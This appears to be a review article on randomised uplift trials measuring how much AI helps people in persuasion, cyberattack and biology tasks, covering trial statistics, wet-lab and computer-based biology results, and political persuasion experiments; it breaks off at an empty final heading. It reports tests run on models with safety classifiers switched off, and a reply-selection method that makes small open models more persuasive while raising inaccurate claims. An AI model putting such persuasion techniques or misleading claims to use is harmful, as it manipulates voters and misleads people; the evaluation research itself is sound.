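# Uplift trials of AI in persuasion, cyberattack and biology: what can be measured and what cannot

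## What does an uplift trial measure, and when is its outcome real?

An uplift trial compares people who have access to an AI system with people who have only the usual tools. The uplift is the difference that AI makes to what they achieve. To study misuse, researchers have run these trials on persuasion, cyberattack and biology, which differ in what a trial may record. A persuasion trial can record how much money people actually gave to a charity after a conversation. A cyber trial can count the participants who broke into a computer system, if someone built or lent the system for the purpose. A biology trial must not let anyone make a weapon, so it has to measure a substitute outcome. The measurement gap is the difference between what a trial records and the harm it is meant to inform us about.

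The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, lists the competing uses. The research institute RAND has applied the word to any gain in human performance from AI access, the British government's AI Safety Institute to harmful tasks only, and OpenAI, when it used the word, to the change from one model version to the next. The effect a trial measures can also be zero or negative, and *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer because some trials find no gain.

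### The parts of a trial

An uplift trial first assigns participants at random to work with or without the AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled ones might choose the AI, and researchers could not separate its effect from the effect of motivation or skill. Random assignment balances both across the groups, apart from chance differences, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce is evidence that access to the AI caused it.

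The control arm consists of the people who work without the AI under test. They normally keep internet access, because a would-be attacker without a chatbot could still use a search engine. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) included this comparison in its early description of such studies in 2024, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) define uplift as doing better than with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which the control arm had Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, while the organisers blocked chatbots on the devices and the network. If the control arm had had no internet access, the measured uplift would have included the benefit of information that participants could have found through a web search.

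Before the trial starts, its organisers choose a primary endpoint, the one outcome by which they will judge it, and preregister it by filing a dated plan. A trial that measures 20 independent outcomes, with no true effect on any of them, still has about a 64% chance of showing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold, so researchers who can pick their outcome afterwards will usually find something to report.

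In persuasion experiments the participants are the audience, whereas in biology and cyber trials they stand in for the attackers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with an AI or with a human persuader, such as an elite debater, or to a control group that chatted with a chatbot about a neutral topic. This design compares AI alone with humans alone, so it measures the effect of replacing a human persuader with an AI. The result is evidence of uplift to a campaign or a fraudster only in so far as they could make the same replacement.

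### Points and ratios

Suppose 10 of 100 people in the control arm complete a task, and 15 of 100 complete it with AI. The percentage-point effect is 15% minus 10%, or 5 points. The risk ratio is 15% divided by 10%, or 1.5. If the task is much harder, and 10 of 1,000 people complete it without AI and 15 of 1,000 with AI, the risk ratio is still 1.5, but the percentage-point effect is only 0.5 points.

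The choice between these two numbers matters a great deal when harm is rare and severe. The extra harm to expect from AI access is roughly the number of people who try, times the point effect, times the damage each success does. If 1,000 people try, a point effect of half a percentage point means five more successes, which is a nuisance if each success is a defaced website and a catastrophe if each is an epidemic. A small point effect therefore doesn't show that the extra harm is small unless the damage per success is also known. The ratio alone isn't enough either, because one and a half times a negligible risk is still negligible.

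The ratio's one advantage is that an analyst can multiply it by an outside estimate of the real success rate. Success rates in a trial depend on how hard the organisers made the task and whom they recruited, so there is little reason to expect the same rates among real attackers. Multiplying by the ratio assumes that it also holds outside the trial, which needs separate evidence.

Rare outcomes also require larger trials. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 690 people in each arm to have 80% power to distinguish an outcome rate of 10% from one of 15%. To distinguish 1% from 1.5%, which is the same ratio, it needs about 7,750 in each arm. If the task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds in either arm, the trial has hit a floor effect, and a finding of "no significant difference"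 is very weak evidence that the AI provides no uplift.

### Scores, and the danger they stand for

A trial can get all of this right and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. External validity is whether a result holds for people, settings and times outside the study. Suppose a trial finds that people donate more to a children's charity after chatting with an AI. Construct validity then depends on whether those donations are a fair measure of "political persuasion", and external validity on whether people who never signed up for a study would have given as much. Recruiting more of the same kind of volunteers would not help answer either question.

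Much of the debate about construct validity in AI concerns benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model with no human user involved. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They split each one into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. A well-known mathematics benchmark, for instance, claims to measure multi-step reasoning (the phenomenon) through school word problems (the task) and counts exact matches with the right answer (the metric). A score measures the phenomenon only to the extent that the task tests it and the metric captures performance on the task. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the articles used uncertainty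 estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered language-model benchmarks in general, so it shows that loose practice is common in the field, but not that any particular test of biological danger is invalid.

Hong and colleagues point out that biology benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test cover factual knowledge and short digital tasks. They don't test hands-on skill or account for novices, who may not know what to ask or may misapply a correct answer. Decisions already rest partly on this kind of knowledge. Anthropic's reasons for putting Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections as a precaution included "continued improvements in CBRN-related knowledge" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). Benchmarks cannot measure how much of the danger comes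 from knowledge, though some of it surely does.

Trials with people were the proposed remedy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions, in place of tests without a sound theory behind them. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that laboratory uplift trials would give stronger evidence than benchmarks, but still defends benchmarks. SecureBio, which builds benchmarks, estimates that one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, against millions for an uplift trial of adequate size. A benchmark can also be rerun on every new model, and it can help rule out a danger if the model plainly lacks the knowledge and the testers tried hard enough to draw it out. These are reasonable grounds for using benchmarks as a cheap early warning, but a high score does not measure harm, and SecureBio concedes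 that the link between the two is poorly understood.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make the general case for trials. They define harmful capability uplift as how much more harm a person could do with a frontier model than with conventional tools alone. They argue that existing safety tests don't measure this. Benchmarks have no user, and when other tests include people, it is mostly to rate how harmful a model's output is. In red teaming, testers try to get a model to produce dangerous output and stop once it does, without checking whether anyone could act on it. Red-team reports also rarely include a comparison with a web search. This seems the most serious of these objections, because a search might turn up the same text.

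Their review of public studies supports the complaint. Eight of the nine entries in their table concern biological or related weapons, and one concerns cyber. Four entries give no sample size, and only one has public data. The review dates from January 2026, and two larger trials have come out since. Hong and colleagues' trial had 153 participants. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a cyber trial with 157 participants for the AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

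Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with conventional tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or only pass on the model's answer. They measure uplift as U = HAI/H, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. When H is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

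The flag needs care in small trials. If none of eight people in a control arm succeeds (one study in their table had arms of eight), the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, so a single lucky success in the AI arm would trigger the flag. Their claim that the ratio allows comparison across tasks and domains is also too strong. If two groups average 20 and 40 points on a marking scheme, U is 2. Adding 20 easy points that everybody earns lowers U to 1.5, though nobody's ability has changed. A ratio means even less on an attitude scale from 0 to 100, and Hackenburg and colleagues report a difference in points. A gain of five means that the average rating moved by five points, not that five more people in a hundred changed their minds.

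Researchers disagree about whether missing a dangerous model or raising a false alarm is the worse error. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a dangerous model is worse, so they ask for 95% power and lenient corrections when a trial tests many outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims, instead of the customary 0.05, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. A trial with enough participants can meet both standards, but when the number of participants is fixed, a stricter threshold reduces power. A trial with 80% power at 0.05 has only about 50% at 0.005. For irreversible harms, the lenient rule seems better for deciding whether to study a model further, and the strict rule for announcing that the model has increased the danger.

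### How close to the harm can an outcome come?

Using human participants solves only part of the problem, because the outcome can still be close to a benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues gave novices a language model and compared them with novices who had only the internet, but the participants worked on sets of biosecurity tasks at a computer. The NTI (2026), a security organisation that has convened a working group on biological evaluations of AI, writes that none of these evaluations, including studies of human uplift, directly measures biological risk.

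The table sorts outcomes into six levels by how close they are to the harm. Examples that name no study are illustrations, and an empty cell marks an outcome that no trial may produce. The cyber example at the level of a real act comes from *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) used models to look for weak settings in its own working cloud system. This was not an uplift trial, but it shows that researchers can take measurements on a real system if its owner consents.

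| Outcome level | Persuasion | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test answer | Hackenburg and colleagues: agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | Score on a written security test | Zhang and colleagues: biosecurity task sets at a computer |
| Plan | Stated intention to vote for a candidate | Written outline of an attack | Vaccaro and colleagues list studies that scored draft acquisition plans |
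| Single step | Click through to a donation page | Aguirre and colleagues: one question within an attack chain | Hong and colleagues: keeping a cell culture alive |
| Whole task in a controlled setting | Gift of play money after a full conversation | Aguirre and colleagues: an attack chain from start to finish | Hong and colleagues: a laboratory workflow with a harmless stand-in |
| Real act | Hackenburg and colleagues: real money given to Save the Children | AISI: weak settings in a working system, with the owner's consent | |
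| Harm itself | | | |

The bottom row is empty in every domain, including persuasion. A gift to Save the Children is a real act that does good, and it is informative because a fraudster wants nearly the same act from a victim, who hands over money after a written conversation, but to a different recipient and because of a false story. In cyberattack trials, the consent of the system's owner makes the attack lawful but may also change it, since an owner who has agreed to a test may not defend the system as a victim would. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can consent on the public's behalf to the making of a pathogen.

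Even an actual attack would not prove that AI caused it, because an attack has no control arm. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without AI, which would make it very hard to prove that the AI was decisive. The best evidence about cause and effect therefore has to come from outcomes short of the harm itself.

How much we can conclude from those lower levels depends on how the steps of a task combine. If a task has five independent steps, and people complete each one 60% of the time without AI and 70% with it, the ratio for a single step is about 1.17. The success rates for the whole task are 7.8% and 16.8%, a ratio of about 2.2, so a trial of one step would badly understate the uplift. But if there is a sixth step that nobody can complete with or without AI, the uplift on the whole task is zero, regardless of the uplift on the other five. Biology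 trials cannot be run at the two levels nearest the harm, so what we can conclude from them depends heavily on whether the stand-in workflow contains the steps at which real attempts fail.

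## What have uplift trials in biology found?

Most biology trials have tested people only on written or on-screen tasks. A few have had people do laboratory work, and in those the measured benefit of AI has so far been smaller and much less certain.

### Written plans

The earliest controlled studies asked people to plan a biological attack and had specialists grade the plans. In one of them, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 small teams worked with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the plans made with a model were not significantly more viable (p = 0.64). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about 64% of such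 studies. But a study of 15 teams could easily miss a sizeable effect, the models dated from the summer of 2023, and the teams sometimes lost time because the models refused to answer.

OpenAI's study, also from 2024, had 100 participants, 50 of them biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists had a research version that refused less. Graders marked the written answers out of ten, and accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. These differences were not statistically significant, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes them as at most a mild uplift. The biologists' larger gain could easily be chance, since each of the four groups had only about 25 people, but it is curious because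 much of the worry about AI concerns novices.

Anthropic later made such trials part of its safety testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Of the seven companies on its list, the institute credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report published with the models, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4. This standard is deliberately low, so that a developer tightens its safeguards even when the evidence is too weak to establish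 the danger.

Gupta and colleagues describe Amazon's trial, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The participants had a little relevant training, which for biology meant at least one college course but no completed degree in the field. Some planned without the model, others planned with it, and a crossover group planned without it one day and revised the plan with it the next. Specialists who did not know which group a plan came from scored its accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success. Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, not biological ones, although plans made with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction.

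In the crossover part of this design, nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the model or from the extra day of work. The comparison between people who planned with the model from the start and people who planned without it avoids this problem.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a trial with better-trained participants. Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists without a background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six participants had only the internet, and 12 also had Mythos Preview without its safeguards.

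Accounts of this trial put the average score at about 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, an increase of roughly 70%. Anthropic reports in the card that the group with the model wrote significantly better protocols, but these still averaged 4.3 critical failures. Anthropic had set a threshold of fewer than 1.8 for a notable result, and the best protocol had two. Nobody produced a complete protocol, so none would have worked despite the higher average score. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic calls difficult even for experts.

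The model also did the task alone, with software tools, and averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, so the biologists don't seem to have added much to what it could do by itself. Earlier groups had averaged 5.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer model is unlikely to have been worse. With about ten people in a group and slightly different conditions, an average can easily move by one failure, and the improvement to 4.3 may also reflect this variation.

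Anthropic also had ten PhD-level biologists use Mythos Preview to construct a catastrophic scenario. The graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. This test had no group without AI, so the graders had to estimate the uplift rather than measure it by comparison.

Anthropic's decisions about later models cannot be converted into a percentage-point effect. In June 2026 it released one model in two forms. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology. Mythos 5, released to a small number of trusted partners, does not have those safeguards. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons.

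### Tasks at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured effect. Across eight task sets, AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate.

That number needs correcting because the interval that Zhang and colleagues give with it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The accuracies they report, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, also fit an odds ratio of about 4. Accuracy itself was about 3.5 times as high with AI, a difference of about 12 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

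The results come from two quite different groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through short-answer tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer coding or design task each, either with AI or without it. Six of the eight task sets were short-answer tests, so the results on those six come from the same ten people, however many questions they answered. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which a typical novice lacks.

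On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while human experts had scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the expert average on three of the four question sets that had one. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, whereas the novices had ample time, so the comparison does not show that AI gives novices a virologist's expertise.

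On most question sets, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who used models. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, the best model alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found questions from that test posted online in full, so this result is weak evidence that novices improved on what the model could do alone.

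Long-Form Virology, a design task, was the only set on which AI brought no gain. The group with AI scored 53.4%, and the group without it scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the published paper on which the task was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to read the right source rather than search for it. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right information quickly. However, the evidence from this set is poor because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

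### In the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial, from late June to late August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The organisers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

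Together, the tasks resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that this virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

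The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks. The table gives the share of all participants who succeeded. Hong and colleagues counted participants who dropped out as failures.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
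| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% |

On the primary endpoint, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, though this narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding against 62.5% of the others. This second comparison is less reliable than it looks, because people who kept attending for eight weeks are not a random sample of those who started, and because Hong and colleagues tested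 several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so the result is less secure than a preregistered one, though other versions of the model gave similar estimates.

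They also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. (Active Site's shorter summary counts 16 of 17.) The steps are far from independent, because the same people appear in all four tasks, and anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, a lead at 21 or more would be almost impossible. As it is, the count is better evidence that the AI group started more tasks and got further in them than it is evidence that AI helped at 21 separate points.

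These gains are compatible with a null result on the primary endpoint. Only nine participants succeeded on that endpoint, and if two more had succeeded with AI and two fewer without it, the risk ratio would have been about 2 instead of 0.79. The endpoint also ignores partial progress, so someone who reached the fourth step of cloning with AI instead of the second would still count as a failure.

The people who finished were probably not typical participants. Producing the virus required living cells, so everyone who produced it had also passed cell culture. If success at cloning and at virus production had been unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have passed every task. The actual rates were two to three times as high, so the same few people tended to succeed at both. They may have needed AI less than the others, while most of the gains on the intermediate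 steps came from people who were not going to finish in eight weeks.

A much smaller study points in the same direction. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. They had three days to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

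The results after a second attempt are harder to use because the reported numbers conflict. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four out of five participants succeeded with AI and three out of five without it, but they also report that one person in the control group succeeded on the first try and only one more on the second, for a total of two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which must have narrowed any difference between the groups. The pilot's observations are more useful. In an earlier version of the study, a chatbot that could see and talk repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

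### What the forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people who did not yet know the result of Hong and colleagues' trial to predict its primary endpoint. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The trial's organisers had planned for even higher rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

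Superforecasters came closest, with median predictions of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Their main error as a group was to badly overrate what beginners can do in a laboratory in eight weeks. They predicted a smaller relative effect of AI than the superforecasters did, a ratio of about 1.3 against 2, and the trial's pooled estimate is 1.4. These predicted ratios compare group medians, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but it is not obvious that the virologists understood AI any worse than the other forecasters did.

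After learning the result, most forecasters changed their view of the danger only a little. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems sensible, given how few successes the trial had in either group.

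### Why is the laboratory effect so much smaller?

Zhang and colleagues' novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI, while Hong and colleagues estimate a ratio of 1.4. Newer models cannot explain the difference, since both studies offered o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. Low statistical power explains some of it. Converting Zhang and colleagues' odds ratios into ratios of success rates, using their control group's rate of 5%, gives an interval of about 2.4 to 5.3. The pooled laboratory interval ends at 2.62, so the two just overlap. The laboratory data are compatible with a true effect of 2 or a little more, but are hard to reconcile with an effect of 3.5.

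The results for the individual tasks don't fit well with the most common explanation, which is hand skills. On this explanation, a chatbot can describe how to keep a culture sterile but cannot show a beginner the movements. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial did rate YouTube as their most helpful resource. But AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It brought no gain in final success at cloning. Cloning also needs careful hands, but much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents, which is closer to what language models do well in tests. If hand skills were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite pattern. The comparison is imperfect, because so many more people succeeded at cell culture that a difference was easier to detect there.

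Errors in the models' output fit the cloning result better. In the chat records, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

The models were capable of some of this work, however. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 77.8% on a task in designing DNA fragments, against 16.7% without it. The task comes from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that combine biology with software tools, on which leading models match or exceed human experts. Its developers also had OpenAI's o4-mini, which participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use too, write and run a protocol on a laboratory robot, and the robot assembled DNA. The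 demonstration had no control arm and doesn't show how often a beginner would get the same result, but it shows that a model of that generation could produce a working protocol for one part of the cloning task when specialists had set it up properly.

That makes poor use of AI a plausible part of the explanation. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process). Between the second and the eighth week, the people who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Hong and colleagues point out that heavier users did no better at cell culture, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. The stronger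 evidence against it is that Zhang and colleagues' novices also used AI poorly, often scoring below the models themselves, and still gained a great deal.

Written tests also differ from laboratory work in a way that seems important for measuring the gap. On a test, a novice can copy the model's answer without understanding it and earn full marks if it is right. In a laboratory, the novice has to turn the answer into dozens of physical actions, notice when one has gone wrong and ask a useful question about it. People without AI can also learn from the laboratory work itself. A beginner can see from dead cells that something went wrong, and participants who submitted DNA for sequencing had the results within 24 hours, whereas someone who takes a written test may never find out which answers were wrong. With eight weeks and unlimited attempts, the internet group could therefore catch up, and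 AI would then appear to affect how soon people succeed more than whether they succeed. The six days saved in cell culture are consistent with this, though no trial has tested it directly.

Models' wrong answers on the hardest design work and beginners' difficulty acting on correct ones explain the pattern better than poor manual skill does. If so, the laboratory effect could grow as models make fewer errors and software does more of the checking, even if beginners' manual skill doesn't improve.

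### Newer models and trained biologists

As of early October 2026, there is no public result from a wet-lab uplift trial with 2026 models, and none from a trial with experienced biologists. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, according to a senior author's lessons from the trial, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial took a team of four more than a year, so any repeat will probably also be out of date by the time it finishes.

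Trials with experts would be harder still. METR's author explains that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is difficult to define when the task is new research rather than an established procedure. Yet experts may be the more important group to study. They can recognise a wrong answer and already know how to work in a laboratory, so the obstacles that held novices back should matter less to them. But they also have less to learn from a model, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

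Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of a repeat with newer models. After the forecasters had seen the 2025 result, their median forecasts were that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

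## How is attitude change measured in AI persuasion experiments, and how large is it?

Persuasion researchers can try to change people's opinions and then ask them what they think, whereas researchers who study biological attacks can't try to cause one. In large British experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot told to persuade has moved opinions by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, though most of that shift fades within months.

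### From the first rating to the second

One example of these experiments is Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, first circulated as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Each participant read a policy proposal and rated agreement with it on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. A computer then randomly assigned the participant to a persuader, human or AI, or to a chatbot that talked about a neutral, non-political topic. Persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and each side wrote about six messages. Afterwards the participant rated the same proposal again.

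The effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings, after a statistical adjustment for the first ratings. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the persuaded group ends at 54 and the neutral group at 42. The effect is 12 points, not 14, because the neutral group moved two points without anyone trying to persuade them.

People rarely give the same answer twice. Someone who mildly disagrees with a proposal might mark 10 the first time and 25 the second. If researchers select people with low first ratings, the second ratings will tend to be higher even if nothing happened in between, since some of the first ratings were low by chance. Chatting for a quarter of an hour may also cheer people up or tire them. The control group, which has a neutral conversation, is subject to the same influences, so subtracting its change in ratings removes them from the estimate.

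### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), used this design to compare 19 language models on 707 political issues. The participants were British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The three experiments had 42,357 different participants, some of whom were counted more than once in the reported total of 76,977.

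Persuasive conversations moved people's attitudes by 9.4 points on average. The most persuasive model was the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 11.8 points, ahead of the larger GPT-4.5 at 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 at 9.1. The researchers also varied how they trained and instructed the models, and the table shows how much each change added to the effect.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
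| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most promising reply, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal information added surprisingly little, given how much of the worry about political chatbots concerns tailored messages. The models received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some conditions also their age, party and other details, but none of these methods added more than a point. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

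The method of picking replies matters more for misuse than its modest average gain suggests. The researchers trained a model on past conversations to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the participant's mind most, and sent that reply. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so safeguards on large commercial systems would not stop a campaign that used this method.

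To estimate what someone could achieve by combining all these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points, partly because they started further from full agreement.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. David Rand, one of the researchers, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot asked for a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

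On this explanation, the false claims are a by-product of making so many claims and don't themselves make the chatbot more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among conditions with similar numbers of claims, those with more inaccurate claims did not produce larger effects. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this is weaker evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

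### Voters and candidates

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies, at least when the candidates are very well known. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump on a 100-point scale and then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured one of them. A chatbot that supported the participant's own candidate made little difference.

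Accounts of the American result differ on which voters moved most. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report a shift of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters, and The Star's *Studies* (2025), a news agency report, gives almost the same figure. Science News instead reports a shift of almost four points among Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot, and 2.3 points among Trump voters. Either way, the average shift was less than four points.

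The same team found shifts of roughly ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections. One plausible reason for the difference is that most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump, who was running for the third time.

The researchers also asked people how they intended to vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 participants in the United States changed their intention, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland. One in 25 is enough to decide a close election if people vote as they say and most of the changes favor the same candidate. In the United States, about a third of the effect on ratings remained after a month.

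### Which models persuade best?

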